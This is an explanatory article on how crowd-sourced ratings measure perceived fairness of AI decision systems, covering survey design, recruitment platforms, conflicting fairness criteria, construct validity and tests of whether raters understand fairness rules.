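# Crowd workers' ratings of AI fairness and what they can and cannot show

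## How a crowd is asked whether an AI system is fair

Companies, courts and public agencies use algorithms to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or release on bail. Whether such a system is fair is partly a matter of statistics, and an auditor can compare how it treats different groups. Researchers now also collect people's opinions about fairness in bulk, usually through short online surveys. A crowd worker, someone paid per task or survey through an online platform, reads about a system and says how fair it is. The survey records perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a system, decision or rule is. Anyone who gives such a judgement is a rater, whether or not they came through a crowd platform.

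Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gathered 39 studies of this sort, with more than 25,000 individual observations. Twenty-three of the studies took place in the United States. Eleven dealt with criminal justice, the most common subject, and seven with decisions about work, mostly hiring.

### One study from start to finish

A rating study starts with a written description of an AI system. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment about hiring and one about bail to find out what people think of algorithms that favour some groups over others. For the hiring experiment, they wrote a vignette, a short fictional description, of an algorithm that had learned from several companies' past hiring decisions. The algorithm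 scores candidates on their résumés and cover letters and uses the scores to recommend people for interviews.

Every rater read that much, and roughly a quarter read nothing more about the algorithm. The rest read one of three versions of an extra paragraph. In these versions, among applicants with similar qualifications, the algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalized groups, more likely to recommend people from historically privileged groups, or equally likely to recommend anyone.

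The researchers call the first two algorithms "affirmative" and "discriminatory" in their paper, but they left both words out of the vignettes because loaded words can sway answers. The vignettes also named no groups, so raters had to decide for themselves who counted as "historically marginalized." The researchers later asked them which groups had come to mind.

The team also varied what raters did before judging the algorithm. Some read two paragraphs on the history of discrimination in American hiring and then judged how fair hiring is. Some judged hiring without reading the history, and the rest went straight to the algorithm. Combining the four versions of the algorithm with these three lead-ins gave twelve groups of about fifty people each.

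Lima and colleagues recruited 600 people for each experiment. A power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, gave 508, and they recruited more in case they had to discard some data. They used the platform Prolific and admitted only US residents, fluent in English, who had completed at least 50 tasks there with an approval rate of at least 95%. The approval rate is the share of a worker's past submissions that researchers accepted. They also spread recruitment over different hours and several days, because the people online on a weekday morning may differ from those online on a Saturday night.

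The main question was "How fair is it for job candidates that the algorithm makes recommendations?" Raters answered on a seven-point scale from 0 ("Not fair at all") to 6 ("Very fair"), though other studies use five points. They also scored the algorithm for trust, objectivity and support, and typed a few answers in their own words. The researchers disabled copy and paste for the typed answers to discourage raters from using a chatbot to write them.

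The study also included two checks. The first, an attention check, tested whether raters were reading by telling them which answer to pick. The second asked them at the end what kind of decision the study had been about. This is close to a comprehension check, which tests whether raters understood the material they were judging, but it is very easy, because someone can know that a survey was about hiring and still have misread what the algorithm does. Raters who failed either check met the study's exclusion criterion, its rule for removing data before analysis. Of the 1,200 people recruited for the two experiments, 1,193 remained. Each rater earned £1.20, at a median rate of £8.50 an hour, which implies that a typical rater took about eight and a half minutes.

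On the 0-to-6 scale, the hiring algorithm that treated similar applicants alike averaged 0.67 points above the one with no extra paragraph. The algorithm favouring marginalized groups averaged 0.55 below that baseline, and the one favouring privileged groups 1.44 below. The lead-ins made no detectable difference. The evidence for this is slightly weaker in the hiring experiment, because participants were not randomly assigned to read the history. The group that read it was added a week later, after the researchers saw that the plain question had made no difference. In the bail experiment, they recruited everyone at the same time, and the lead-ins made no detectable difference there either.

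### Where the raters come from

Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in late 2005, was for years the best-known source of raters. "Requesters" posted small tasks, and workers chose which to do and were paid once the requester approved the result. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one point. She turned to the platform in 2015, after an illness, and came to rely on it as a full-time job. She says that the pay was generally poor and that many workers were single parents, caregivers or people with disabilities.

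*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) was a typical fairness study on the platform. Its participants, US workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks, played employers choosing among candidates and earned 85 cents, including a bonus, for about six minutes. In a less typical experiment, described in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), raters judged an algorithm that decides which Mechanical Turk workers receive the "Master" qualification, which opens up better-paid tasks. These raters had a personal stake in the question, which people rating a fictional bail algorithm usually don't.

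Amazon permanently shut Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), and studies that depended on it have had to move. In Purdue University's *HRPP Newsletter* (2026), the office that oversees research on human subjects told investigators that studies exempt from full review could switch to Prolific without filing a modification, as long as only the recruitment platform changed and the participant population stayed the same. But changing the platform probably changes the population too, at least slightly. Researchers also can no longer return to the old pool to test whether a result from 2020 depended more on the question or on the people who answered it.

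Prolific admits far fewer people. According to its *Methodological Justification Pack*, the company invites 13% of those on its waiting list, and 55% of those invited pass its entry checks, so about one applicant in fourteen gets in. The checks include a live video selfie that has to match a government identity document. Prolific tells applicants that invitations depend on which demographics and expertise the pool needs, so some people wait hours and others months. The company requires researchers to pay at least $8 or £6 an hour. In *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*, it advertises more than 200,000 active participants and over 300 filters for choosing among them.

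Researchers use the filters differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, required participants to be US residents with a bachelor's degree, an approval rate of 99% and between 100 and 1,000 completed studies. The upper limit was meant to keep out full-time crowd workers, who may not resemble real jurors. Mechanical Turk tasks were often tiny, so the counts are not directly comparable, but a minimum of 5,000 tasks favors the full-time workers that a maximum of 1,000 studies is meant to exclude.

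The same team paid $10 for a median of 48 minutes' work, and Prolific charged a third on top. Of 212 participants, the researchers excluded four who failed both attention checks, but still paid them. They rejected nine others who showed signs of using AI to answer. Rejection is harsher than exclusion because it goes on the worker's record, and Prolific removes people who collect too many rejections. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 crowd studies of people making decisions with AI and found that researchers most often set the base pay by rule of thumb and gave no reason for the amount.

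Cint, by contrast, is an exchange where researchers and market-research firms buy survey responses. Most respondents belong to other companies' panels. Cint lists more than 800 suppliers with over 4,600 panels, and the suppliers invite people by e-mail, by text message or through a link in an app or on a page of paid offers. In 2021 Cint bought Lucid, another such marketplace. Researchers can also get respondents through resellers. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* surveyed 11,114 US adults from CloudResearch, which had sourced them from Cint's Lucid marketplace.

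Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Cint all provide opt-in samples, made up of people who signed themselves up for surveys. Nobody knows how likely each person was to end up in such a sample, whereas researchers who draw people at random from a population do know this.

### Three fairness criteria and 200 job applicants

The raters in the hiring study judged a rule stated in plain words. Computer scientists prefer to write such rules as fairness criteria, mathematical conditions that a system's decisions must meet to count as fair between groups. The literature contains more than twenty, and decisions that meet one can fail another.

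A company has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 60 are qualified, and in group B 30 are. Those shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. Why they differ is left open, though plenty of people would want to know before calling anything fair. Three criteria the company might try to meet are:

- Demographic parity: the same share of each group receives the favourable decision, here a job offer. In symbols, P(offer | A) = P(offer | B).
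- Equal opportunity: the same share of the qualified people in each group receives an offer, so P(offer | qualified, A) = P(offer | qualified, B).
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and the same share of the unqualified people in each group receives an offer too.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) formally defines all three. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "statistical parity", "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking" among the other names for demographic parity.

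Suppose the company can tell perfectly who is qualified and makes offers to exactly those 90 people. In both groups, every qualified applicant gets an offer and no unqualified applicant does, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold. Demographic parity fails because 60% of group A gets an offer, compared with 30% of group B.

A manager then objects that group A got 60 offers and group B got 30, so the company restores parity by giving each group 45 of the 90 offers, choosing qualified applicants first. Now only 45 of group A's 60 qualified applicants (75%) get an offer, while all 30 of group B's do, along with 15 unqualified applicants from group B.

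The company could also make more offers, 60 to each group. Every qualified applicant would then get one, and demographic parity and equal opportunity would both hold. But 30 offers would go to unqualified people, all in group B, so equalized odds would fail. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) raises the objection that, when base rates differ, a system can satisfy demographic parity by accepting unqualified people from the group with fewer offers until the offer rates match.

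| Offers to A and B | Share of the qualified with an offer (A, B) | Share of the unqualified with an offer (A, B) | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 30 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| 45 and 45 | 75%, 100% | 0%, 21% | Demographic parity |
| 60 and 60 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 43% | Demographic parity, equal opportunity |

No other way of allocating offers avoids this. Let *t* be the share of qualified applicants who get an offer and *f* the share of unqualified applicants who do. Under equalized odds, *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. Group A's overall offer rate is then 0.6*t* + 0.4*f*, and group B's is 0.3*t* + 0.7*f*. The difference is 0.3(*t* − *f*), which must be zero for demographic parity. That happens only when *t* equals *f*, meaning qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to get an offer. A lottery would satisfy both criteria,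 but few companies would want to hire that way.

Other pairs of criteria also conflict. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) applies one such result to wages. If two groups differ and the employer measures work imperfectly, no pay scheme can guarantee both that people who do the same work get the same pay and that people who get the same pay do the same work, regardless of group. Better measurement reduces this conflict, but it does not help with demographic parity, which failed in the hiring example even though the company could judge everyone perfectly.

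When base rates differ, criteria like these generally cannot all hold at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Peng and colleagues note that Darlington, writing about university admissions in 1971, suggested polling people to find out which trade-offs they would accept. That is one reason researchers turned to public opinion. Starke and colleagues report another reason from several authors, that people who have to live with these decisions may not accept a system as legitimate if nobody consulted them. Raters' answers so far seem to depend on the setting. Lima and colleagues cite one study in which raters favoured equalized odds for predicting child maltreatment, and another in which raters favoured bail algorithms that raise false alarms at the same rate for each group.

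### From a click to a conclusion

One rater in the hiring study reads that the algorithm treats similar applicants alike and clicks 5. Many assumptions must hold before that rating can support a claim about how companies ought to hire.

The question has to measure fairness. Here, raters were asked how fair it is that the algorithm makes recommendations, and someone who dislikes the idea of software reading résumés might choose 1 whatever rule the software follows. Raters also have to understand the rule, which is easy enough with "equally likely" but much harder with equalized odds, and they would have to give much the same answer if asked again a week later. They have to be paying attention, because someone hurrying through for £1.20 can choose 5 without reading anything, and they have to be people, because a chatbot can choose 5 too. The researcher then averages several hundred ratings,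 and that average has to represent a known group, which is hard to achieve with raters who signed themselves up.

Strength in one part of a study does not make up for weakness in another. A huge sample does not fix a question that everybody misread, and careful readers may still be unlike the public. Even if every part of the study is sound, the researcher has learned only what a certain population thinks of a certain algorithm. Deciding what the company should do requires a further argument about why that opinion ought to count, which recruiting more raters cannot provide.

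## What a fairness rating measures

A rating of perceived fairness is one person's answer to one question about one object, based on the information and often the alternatives that person was shown. If a researcher changes any of these, the average rating can change even if nobody's views on fairness have. "Raters found the algorithm fair" therefore means little unless we know what they judged and what they compared it with.

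A researcher studying the company with 200 applicants could ask raters to judge several different things. She could ask whether it is fair for the algorithm to use an input feature such as an applicant's postcode. She could ask about the distribution of outcomes (60 offers to group A and 30 to group B), or about the procedure, such as whether a rejected applicant can get a person to look again. She could show raters two algorithms that make different mistakes and ask which is fairer, or ask about the system as a whole, as the hiring study did. If a chatbot writes the company's rejection letters, she could ask whether a particular letter is fair, which would be a rating of a generative model's output. A sensible rater might judge some of these fair and others unfair. Starke and colleagues found that researchers in this field differ widely in how they define and measure fairness, so this section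 groups the main studies by what they asked raters to judge.

### Judging what goes into a decision

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked whether it is fair to use particular input features. They told raters that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide who gets bail. The program was COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime, partly from a long questionnaire. Raters saw ten kinds of information from the questionnaire, each with a sample question such as "What were your usual grades in high school?" They rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that using each kind to decide bail is fair. The main survey had 196 raters from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a survey firm's panel.

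Nearly all the Mechanical Turk raters accepted using the current charges (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). Only 26% accepted the criminal history of friends and family, and 21% accepted education and school behaviour. The raters split almost evenly on personality. Most raters called five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten directly records race or gender.

To find out why, the researchers had raters score every feature on eight properties. Raters judged whether the information is reliable, relevant and private, whether a person can change it by choice, and whether it causes the behaviour that the court worries about. They also judged whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle or harm groups that the law protects, and whether it results from belonging to such a group. A statistical model used only a rater's property scores to predict whether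 that rater had called the feature fair. It was right about 88% of the time on Mechanical Turk and 87% on the panel. Relevance had the strongest effect. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance of that rating to 71%. The two properties closest to discrimination, harm to protected groups and origin in group membership, had no detectable effect.

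The researchers concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about facts, such as whether a feature causes crime. This is encouraging, because more data can settle some factual disagreements. But the conclusion depends on raters using "relevant" to mean something other than "fair". A rater who thinks it wrong to hold school grades against a defendant may call the grades irrelevant for that reason. The model would then be using the rater's relevance rating to predict a fairness rating that expresses the same judgement.

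Albach and James Wright tested this possibility in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021). They repeated the bail survey and added five other kinds of decision: child protection, hospital care, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. They surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers, 485 of them in the main survey. The property scores again predicted the fairness ratings, with 82% accuracy when they pooled the six domains, and a model trained on one domain worked about as well on the others. But relevance alone often predicted the ratings as well as all eight properties together.

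Albach then repeated the survey with 585 new workers, replacing "relevant" with a statement that using the information would make the decisions more accurate. If "relevant" had been just a synonym for "fair", the replacement should have predicted poorly. Predictions got worse in five of the six domains, which suggests that some raters had used the word that way, but the accuracy statement was still usually a better predictor than the other seven properties combined. A third survey, of 592 workers, left relevance out, and the remaining properties predicted hardly any better than before.

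Albach concludes that raters mostly consider whether a feature makes decisions more accurate, although this pattern was weaker in two domains among some groups of raters. I would put more weight on this conclusion than on the original finding, because the accuracy statement is harder to confuse with a moral judgment.

 Both surveys, though, had raters judge features one at a time, without showing them who would get bail as a result.

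### Judging errors and outcomes

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed raters algorithms' predictions and inferred a fairness criterion from their choices. They recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each screen showed ten fictional people with their race and gender, what was actually true of each, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted. The worker chose the algorithm that was "more discriminatory" and explained the choice.

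The researchers compared these choices with four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) and equal false negative rates (the share of true cases that the algorithm misses). For each criterion, they calculated how unequally algorithm 1 and algorithm 2 treated the groups, giving the values E₁ and E₂. They assumed that someone who judges fairness by that criterion picks algorithm 1 as more discriminatory with probability e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂), so this person usually picks the more unequal algorithm but sometimes picks the other by mistake.

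Every criterion started with a probability of 25%, and each answer raised or lowered it. Suppose an answer is 70% likely from a believer in demographic parity and 40% likely from a believer in any other criterion. That answer raises demographic parity from 25% to about 37%, and five such answers in a row raise it to about 85%. A program chose each new screen to separate the criteria as quickly as possible, so 20 screens were enough. With randomly chosen screens, the researchers' simulations needed at least 600.

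Demographic parity matched 80% of raters in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, each with a probability above 80%. No other criterion matched more than 4%. The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most raters for crime and equal accuracy to match the most for cancer.

Some raters may have matched demographic parity only because they ignored the half of the screen that showed what was actually true of the ten people. Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that a rater can apply without that information. One typical comment from a rater matched to it was "It expected only black females to reoffend." The researchers partly addressed this problem with a second version that calculated the group differences for the rater. In that version, demographic parity matched 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer, which the paper wrongly describes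 as a majority.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) made the trade-offs explicit by asking each of 502 Mechanical Turk workers to compare two bail models with opposite flaws. For example, one model was equally accurate for white and African-American defendants but wrongly denied bail more often in one group, while the other had equal rates of these false positives but unequal accuracy. The remaining pairs involved the share of each group granted bail and whether the model used race as an input.

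Raters tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a sizeable number strongly preferred each side of every trade-off. The overall preference may partly reflect a difference in the models' accuracy. The model with equal accuracy was right 61% of the time for both groups, while the model with equal false positive rates was right 79% of the time for one group and 53% for the other, which averages 66% if the groups are the same size. A rater who cared only about overall accuracy would therefore also have had a reason to choose equal false positive rates.

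Harrison and colleagues also asked about bias and fairness separately, and some raters called a model unbiased but unfair, in some cases because it wrongly denied bail to many people in both groups. For most of the trade-offs, raters preferred a human judge to either model, even when they considered a model unbiased. They mentioned accountability, ethical reasoning and attention to the individual, which are largely concerns about procedure.

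### Dividing money

Loans and scholarships give raters something more concrete to judge than an error rate. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) described a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or split it in proportion to the repayment rates. Only the proportional split satisfies what they call calibrated fairness, which means giving people a good in proportion to their merit. If the repayment rates are r₁ and r₂, the first applicant gets r₁/(r₁ + r₂) of the money. Calibration means something different for a risk score, where 70% of the people given a 70% risk should go on to do what was predicted.

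The 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the first experiment each saw one pair of repayment rates and knew nothing else about the applicants:

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Differences the researchers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Proportional rated above equal, and equal above all to one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional rated above both alternatives |
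| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional and all to one both rated above equal |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional rated above equal |

A second experiment, with 1,800 workers, added the applicants' race. Workers again rated the proportional split fairest overall. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they also rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, but only if the better applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues take this as support for affirmative action.

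The evidence for calibrated fairness as a principle is weaker than the evidence for the proportional split. That split always lies between the other two, so people who like a compromise would choose it even with no view about merit. Another definition in the study says only that a worse applicant must never do better than a better one, which permits all three splits. The researchers reasoned that its supporters should rate all three about equally, but a person can treat that rule as a minimum and still find some of the permitted splits fairer than others.

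In *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024), 480 Prolific participants rated rankings of eight students on a scale from 1 to 6. A committee had ranked the students for merit scholarships, from $8,000 for the top student down to $1,000 for the last. Participants saw the students' grades and their groups, which were either black and white or the invented "purple" and "yellow".

The researchers built the rankings around two measures of demographic parity. NDKL measures whether each group has its proportional share of the top places at every cut-off. ARP pairs every student in one group with every student in the other and compares how often each group ranks higher. Raters mostly wanted students ranked by grade. With four students in each group, they rated the grade order as fair even when it put one whole group above the other, which both measures score as completely unfair.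 That ranking gave the higher group $26,000 and the lower group $10,000.

Raters also tended to prefer rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP. But many of the NDKL rankings were closer to the grade order, and in one set the NDKL ranking was identical to it. The researchers give this as the main reason for the preference, so the preference is weak evidence of which measure of parity people find more convincing.

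### Whether the results conflict

Set side by side, the studies seem to show the public wanting five different things:

| Study | What raters judged | What they tended to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Use of one piece of information in a bail decision | Information they considered relevant |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Which of two algorithms is more discriminatory | Demographic parity |
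| Harrison and colleagues | Two flawed bail models | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy |
| Saxena and colleagues | A loan officer's division of money | Shares in proportion to repayment rates |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues | A committee's scholarship ranking | The order of the grades |

Most of these findings are compatible. Someone can think that school grades should decide a merit scholarship but have no place in a bail hearing. Someone can also prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy and still favor demographic parity, because that comparison didn't include demographic parity as an option.

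The two crime studies also disagree about demographic parity, and this disagreement is harder to explain. Only one of Harrison and colleagues' models was overwhelmingly rated fair, and it granted bail to more African-American than white defendants without using race as an input. That model violates demographic parity, which supposedly captured the views of 80% of raters in Srivastava and colleagues' study. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that they reached a different conclusion with a different method. Their raters judged what was "fair" from summary percentages, while Srivastava and colleagues' raters judged what was "discriminatory" from ten individual cases. Harrison and colleagues' raters also knew that the model didn't use race, which may have reassured them. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but the two studies can't separate their effects.

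Ratings may also depend on who makes the decision. The loan study described a human loan officer and the scholarship study a human committee, so raters in neither study judged an algorithm. In a pilot with 50 workers, Albach found no significant difference between descriptions that mentioned machine learning and descriptions of a human decision, but a sample that small could easily miss one. Albach also describes an experiment by Lee in which people rated algorithms and human managers as equally fair at tasks like scheduling, but algorithms as less fair at tasks like hiring.

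These studies, nearly all from 2018 to 2021, were mostly designed to find which criterion or properties people care about. Newer studies look more closely at what raters believe about the groups. In the 2025 hiring and bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, ratings depended on whether an algorithm favoured marginalized or privileged people, a distinction that demographic parity does not make. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied what raters knew about the reasons for a gap. Their 85 participants came from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups, so they were not crowd workers, and many probably knew more about machine learning than the public does.

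These participants rated systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and Race A had three times as much data. Participants then rated three possible final systems: 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. When they had no information about a gap between the single-race models, or knew there was none, they preferred equal accuracy. When they saw a gap, they often considered it fair for the final system to keep it. They were more accepting of a gap they attributed to the difficulty of the task than of one they attributed to poor data collection.

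This helps to explain why raters favour parity in one study and not in another, since most earlier surveys left people to guess why the groups differed. But the system that keeps the gap is no better for Race A than the one with 88% for both, and it is worse for Race B, so it is hard to see why anyone would call it fairer. Given the two separate models, some participants may have been rating which result seemed realistic rather than which was fair.

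### Construct validity

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach explain in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many things researchers want to measure, such as a person's risk of reoffending, are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers must infer them from things they can observe, which requires assumptions. For example, a court might use arrests to stand in for crimes, although police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime and do arrest some people who haven't. Construct validity is the degree to which a survey question or other measure captures the construct it is meant to measure.

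Jacobs and Wallach borrow several tests of validity from the social sciences. A measure should look plausible and cover the whole construct. It should agree with other measures of the same construct, differ from measures of other things, and relate to the rest of the world as theory predicts. They also ask what happens when people start using the measure. A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others, and no single test is decisive.

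Several of the studies above include such tests, whether or not the researchers described them that way. By replacing the word "relevant", Albach tested whether two questions measured different things. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had five people think aloud while answering a draft of their survey, and rewrote questions until no new problems came up. Harrison and colleagues asked about "fair" and "unbiased" separately, and showed that the two words are not interchangeable.

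It also matters which construct the researcher has in mind. A rating can be a good measure of perceived fairness and a poor measure of how a system treats people. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*

 illustrates the difference. In one part of that 2024 study, people who were themselves subject to a model's decisions rated how fair it was, and the ratings did not reliably follow either how equally the model treated the groups or whether it was biased against the rater's own group. This is no reason to doubt that the ratings recorded people's opinions. It is a reason not to use them in place of an audit.

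Jacobs and Wallach add that fairness is an essentially contested construct, meaning that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. A researcher can't resolve that disagreement by writing a better question, but she can say which idea of fairness the question is about and check that raters understood it that way.

### One question or several

Most of these studies measured fairness with a single question about each thing rated. This makes it clear what was asked, and raters who judge ten features or seven rankings don't have to answer a dozen questions about each. But a single answer contains an unknown amount of noise, from causes such as a slip of the mouse or a passing mood. Researchers can reduce the noise by asking several related questions, called items, and averaging the answers, if the items measure the same thing.

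Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, took the second approach. In June 2025 they surveyed 488 people in Germany about generative AI in legal disputes, using a commercial panel with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord both get advice from an AI tool, fail to agree, and then go through mediation by another AI tool without a human judge.

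Before the story, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that AI recommendations are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased. Each person's score for the "perceived fairness of AI" was the average of the three answers, and the mean score was 2.92. The survey was about generative AI, but the three items asked about AI recommendations in general, and nobody rated an actual piece of advice or a proposed settlement. Even if they had, a single text can't show whether the model would have written the same thing for a different tenant. A rater would need to compare many outputs to judge fairness between groups.

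The researchers reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for the three items. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how closely the answers to a set of items move together. For *k* items, it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, alpha is 1. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 or more as acceptable, so 0.87 is high. If the three items vary equally, an alpha of 0.87 means that the average correlation between them is about 0.69.

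An alpha of 0.87 shows that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, but not why they did. People who like AI will probably call it trustworthy, fair and unbiased, and people who dislike it will probably reject all three descriptions, so the answers would be correlated even if nobody had thought about fairness. Items about whether AI is useful, exciting and pleasant might well produce an equally high alpha, but their average would not be a fairness score. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so ten items with an average correlation of only 0.4 would reach 0.87 too.

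Averaging can also hide real differences. Someone who answers 3 to all three items gets the same score, 3, as someone who considers AI unbiased (5) but neither fair nor trustworthy (2 and 2). The second person resembles the raters who objected to a bail model that wronged both groups equally. A high alpha means that such people are probably uncommon in the sample, but they are the ones who distinguish fairness from the absence of bias.

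The three items also leave out being heard by another person, which many people would count as part of a fair procedure. When Kieslich and colleagues asked people to describe the risks of AI mediation in their own words, the most common answer was errors, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy.

The uncertainty about what the score measures affects how to interpret the study's main statistical result. People who scored one point higher on perceived fairness also rated AI's benefits more favorably relative to its risks, by about 0.27 points on a five-point scale for legal advice and 0.31 points for mediation. Kieslich and colleagues interpret this as a link between believing that AI can be fair and accepting its risks. If the score mostly reflects a liking for AI, the result is much less interesting, because it shows only that people who like AI see more benefit in it. The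 analysis controlled for how much people knew about AI and how often they used it, but not for how much they liked it.

The result doesn't come merely from some people agreeing with every favourable statement put to them. Respondents also answered questions about whether the German legal system is fair, unbiased and trustworthy. Those answers were consistent with one another (alpha = 0.91) but had no detectable link with accepting the risks of legal AI. To separate fairness from a general liking for AI, researchers would need to add items that measure liking, or make a system less fair while keeping it just as useful and check whether the fairness score falls.

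## Whether raters understand what they judge

Even a well-written question about fairness produces a misleading rating if the rater misreads what she is rating. In the example with 200 job applicants, she might miss that group B has fewer qualified people. She might understand the situation but misread the criterion, taking equal opportunity to mean that both groups get the same number of offers. Or she might understand both and still answer from her own idea of fairness when the researcher wanted her to apply the stated rule.

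Researchers mostly either explain the situation to raters or simplify it. Lima and colleagues explained what bail decisions involve to everyone in their bail experiment, because people know less about bail than about hiring. Tong and colleagues simplified their cancer scenario by giving the accuracy of each racial group's model and leaving out base rates, which here would be how common cancer is in each group. They expected base rates to confuse people, who would have to see that if 2% of a group has cancer, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is 98% accurate. After eight computer science students had tried a draft, the team still had to add a sentence to remove an ambiguity about the training data. The simplification probably helped, but many fairness criteria conflict because base rates differ, so these raters never saw the hardest part of the problem.

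### A nine-question test

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether people understand fairness criteria. They first went through a draft survey in person with nine people from the Washington area. Some ignored the rule they were given and answered from their own notions of fairness, so the team rewrote parts of the survey and added a question about whether people had used the rule.

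Study 1 ran in August 2019 with 147 US adults recruited through Cint. It covered only demographic parity, which the researchers considered the simplest criterion. They presented it as a rule for a human decision-maker, so that opinions about algorithms wouldn't interfere. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. Other raters read about a manager giving out awards or a teacher giving out lollipops for art projects.

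Nine questions then tested whether participants understood the rule. One asked how many offers women must get if 100 men and 200 women apply and 10 men get offers (the answer is 20). Another asked whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). Three showed pictures of six applicants and asked whether a set of decisions obeyed the rule.

The mean score was 6.2 out of 9. Two of the questions had four options and seven had two, so someone guessing at random would score 2 × ¼ + 7 × ½ = 4 points on average. If raters either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about 44% of the answers.

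The score seems to measure understanding. Cronbach's alpha was 0.71, just above the usual minimum. More convincingly, people who correctly explained the rule in their own words averaged 7.71, while those who explained it incorrectly averaged 4.24, barely better than guessing. The scenario made no detectable difference, although raters thought a fair hiring decision deserved about 15 hours of effort and a fair distribution of lollipops about three.

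### Four rules compared

In early 2020, Saha and colleagues recruited 349 people for Study 2 and randomly gave each one of four hiring rules, this time with pictures of the applicants.

| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Alpha for all nine questions | Questions kept | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get an offer | 0.64 | 7 | 0.43 |
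| Equal opportunity, false-negative version | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | 0.39 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity, false-positive version | Share of unqualified applicants who get an offer | 0.49 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Equalized odds | Both of the shares used in the two equal-opportunity versions | 0.62 | 8 | 0.44 |

The test was much less reliable this time, with an alpha of only 0.38 across all four rules. For each rule, the researchers therefore dropped the questions that correlated weakly with the rest, then expressed each score as a fraction of the maximum. The mean adjusted score was 0.53.

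Guessing would give an average score of about 0.42 across the four rules. By the same calculation as before, raters knew only about a fifth of the answers. This estimate is rough because people with a firm misconception can score below chance and lower the average, but it is hard to conclude from an average of 0.53 that a typical rater understood her rule.

Raters with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than those who hadn't finished high school, which is a large difference when the average rater scored only about 0.11 above guessing. A high school diploma alone made no difference.

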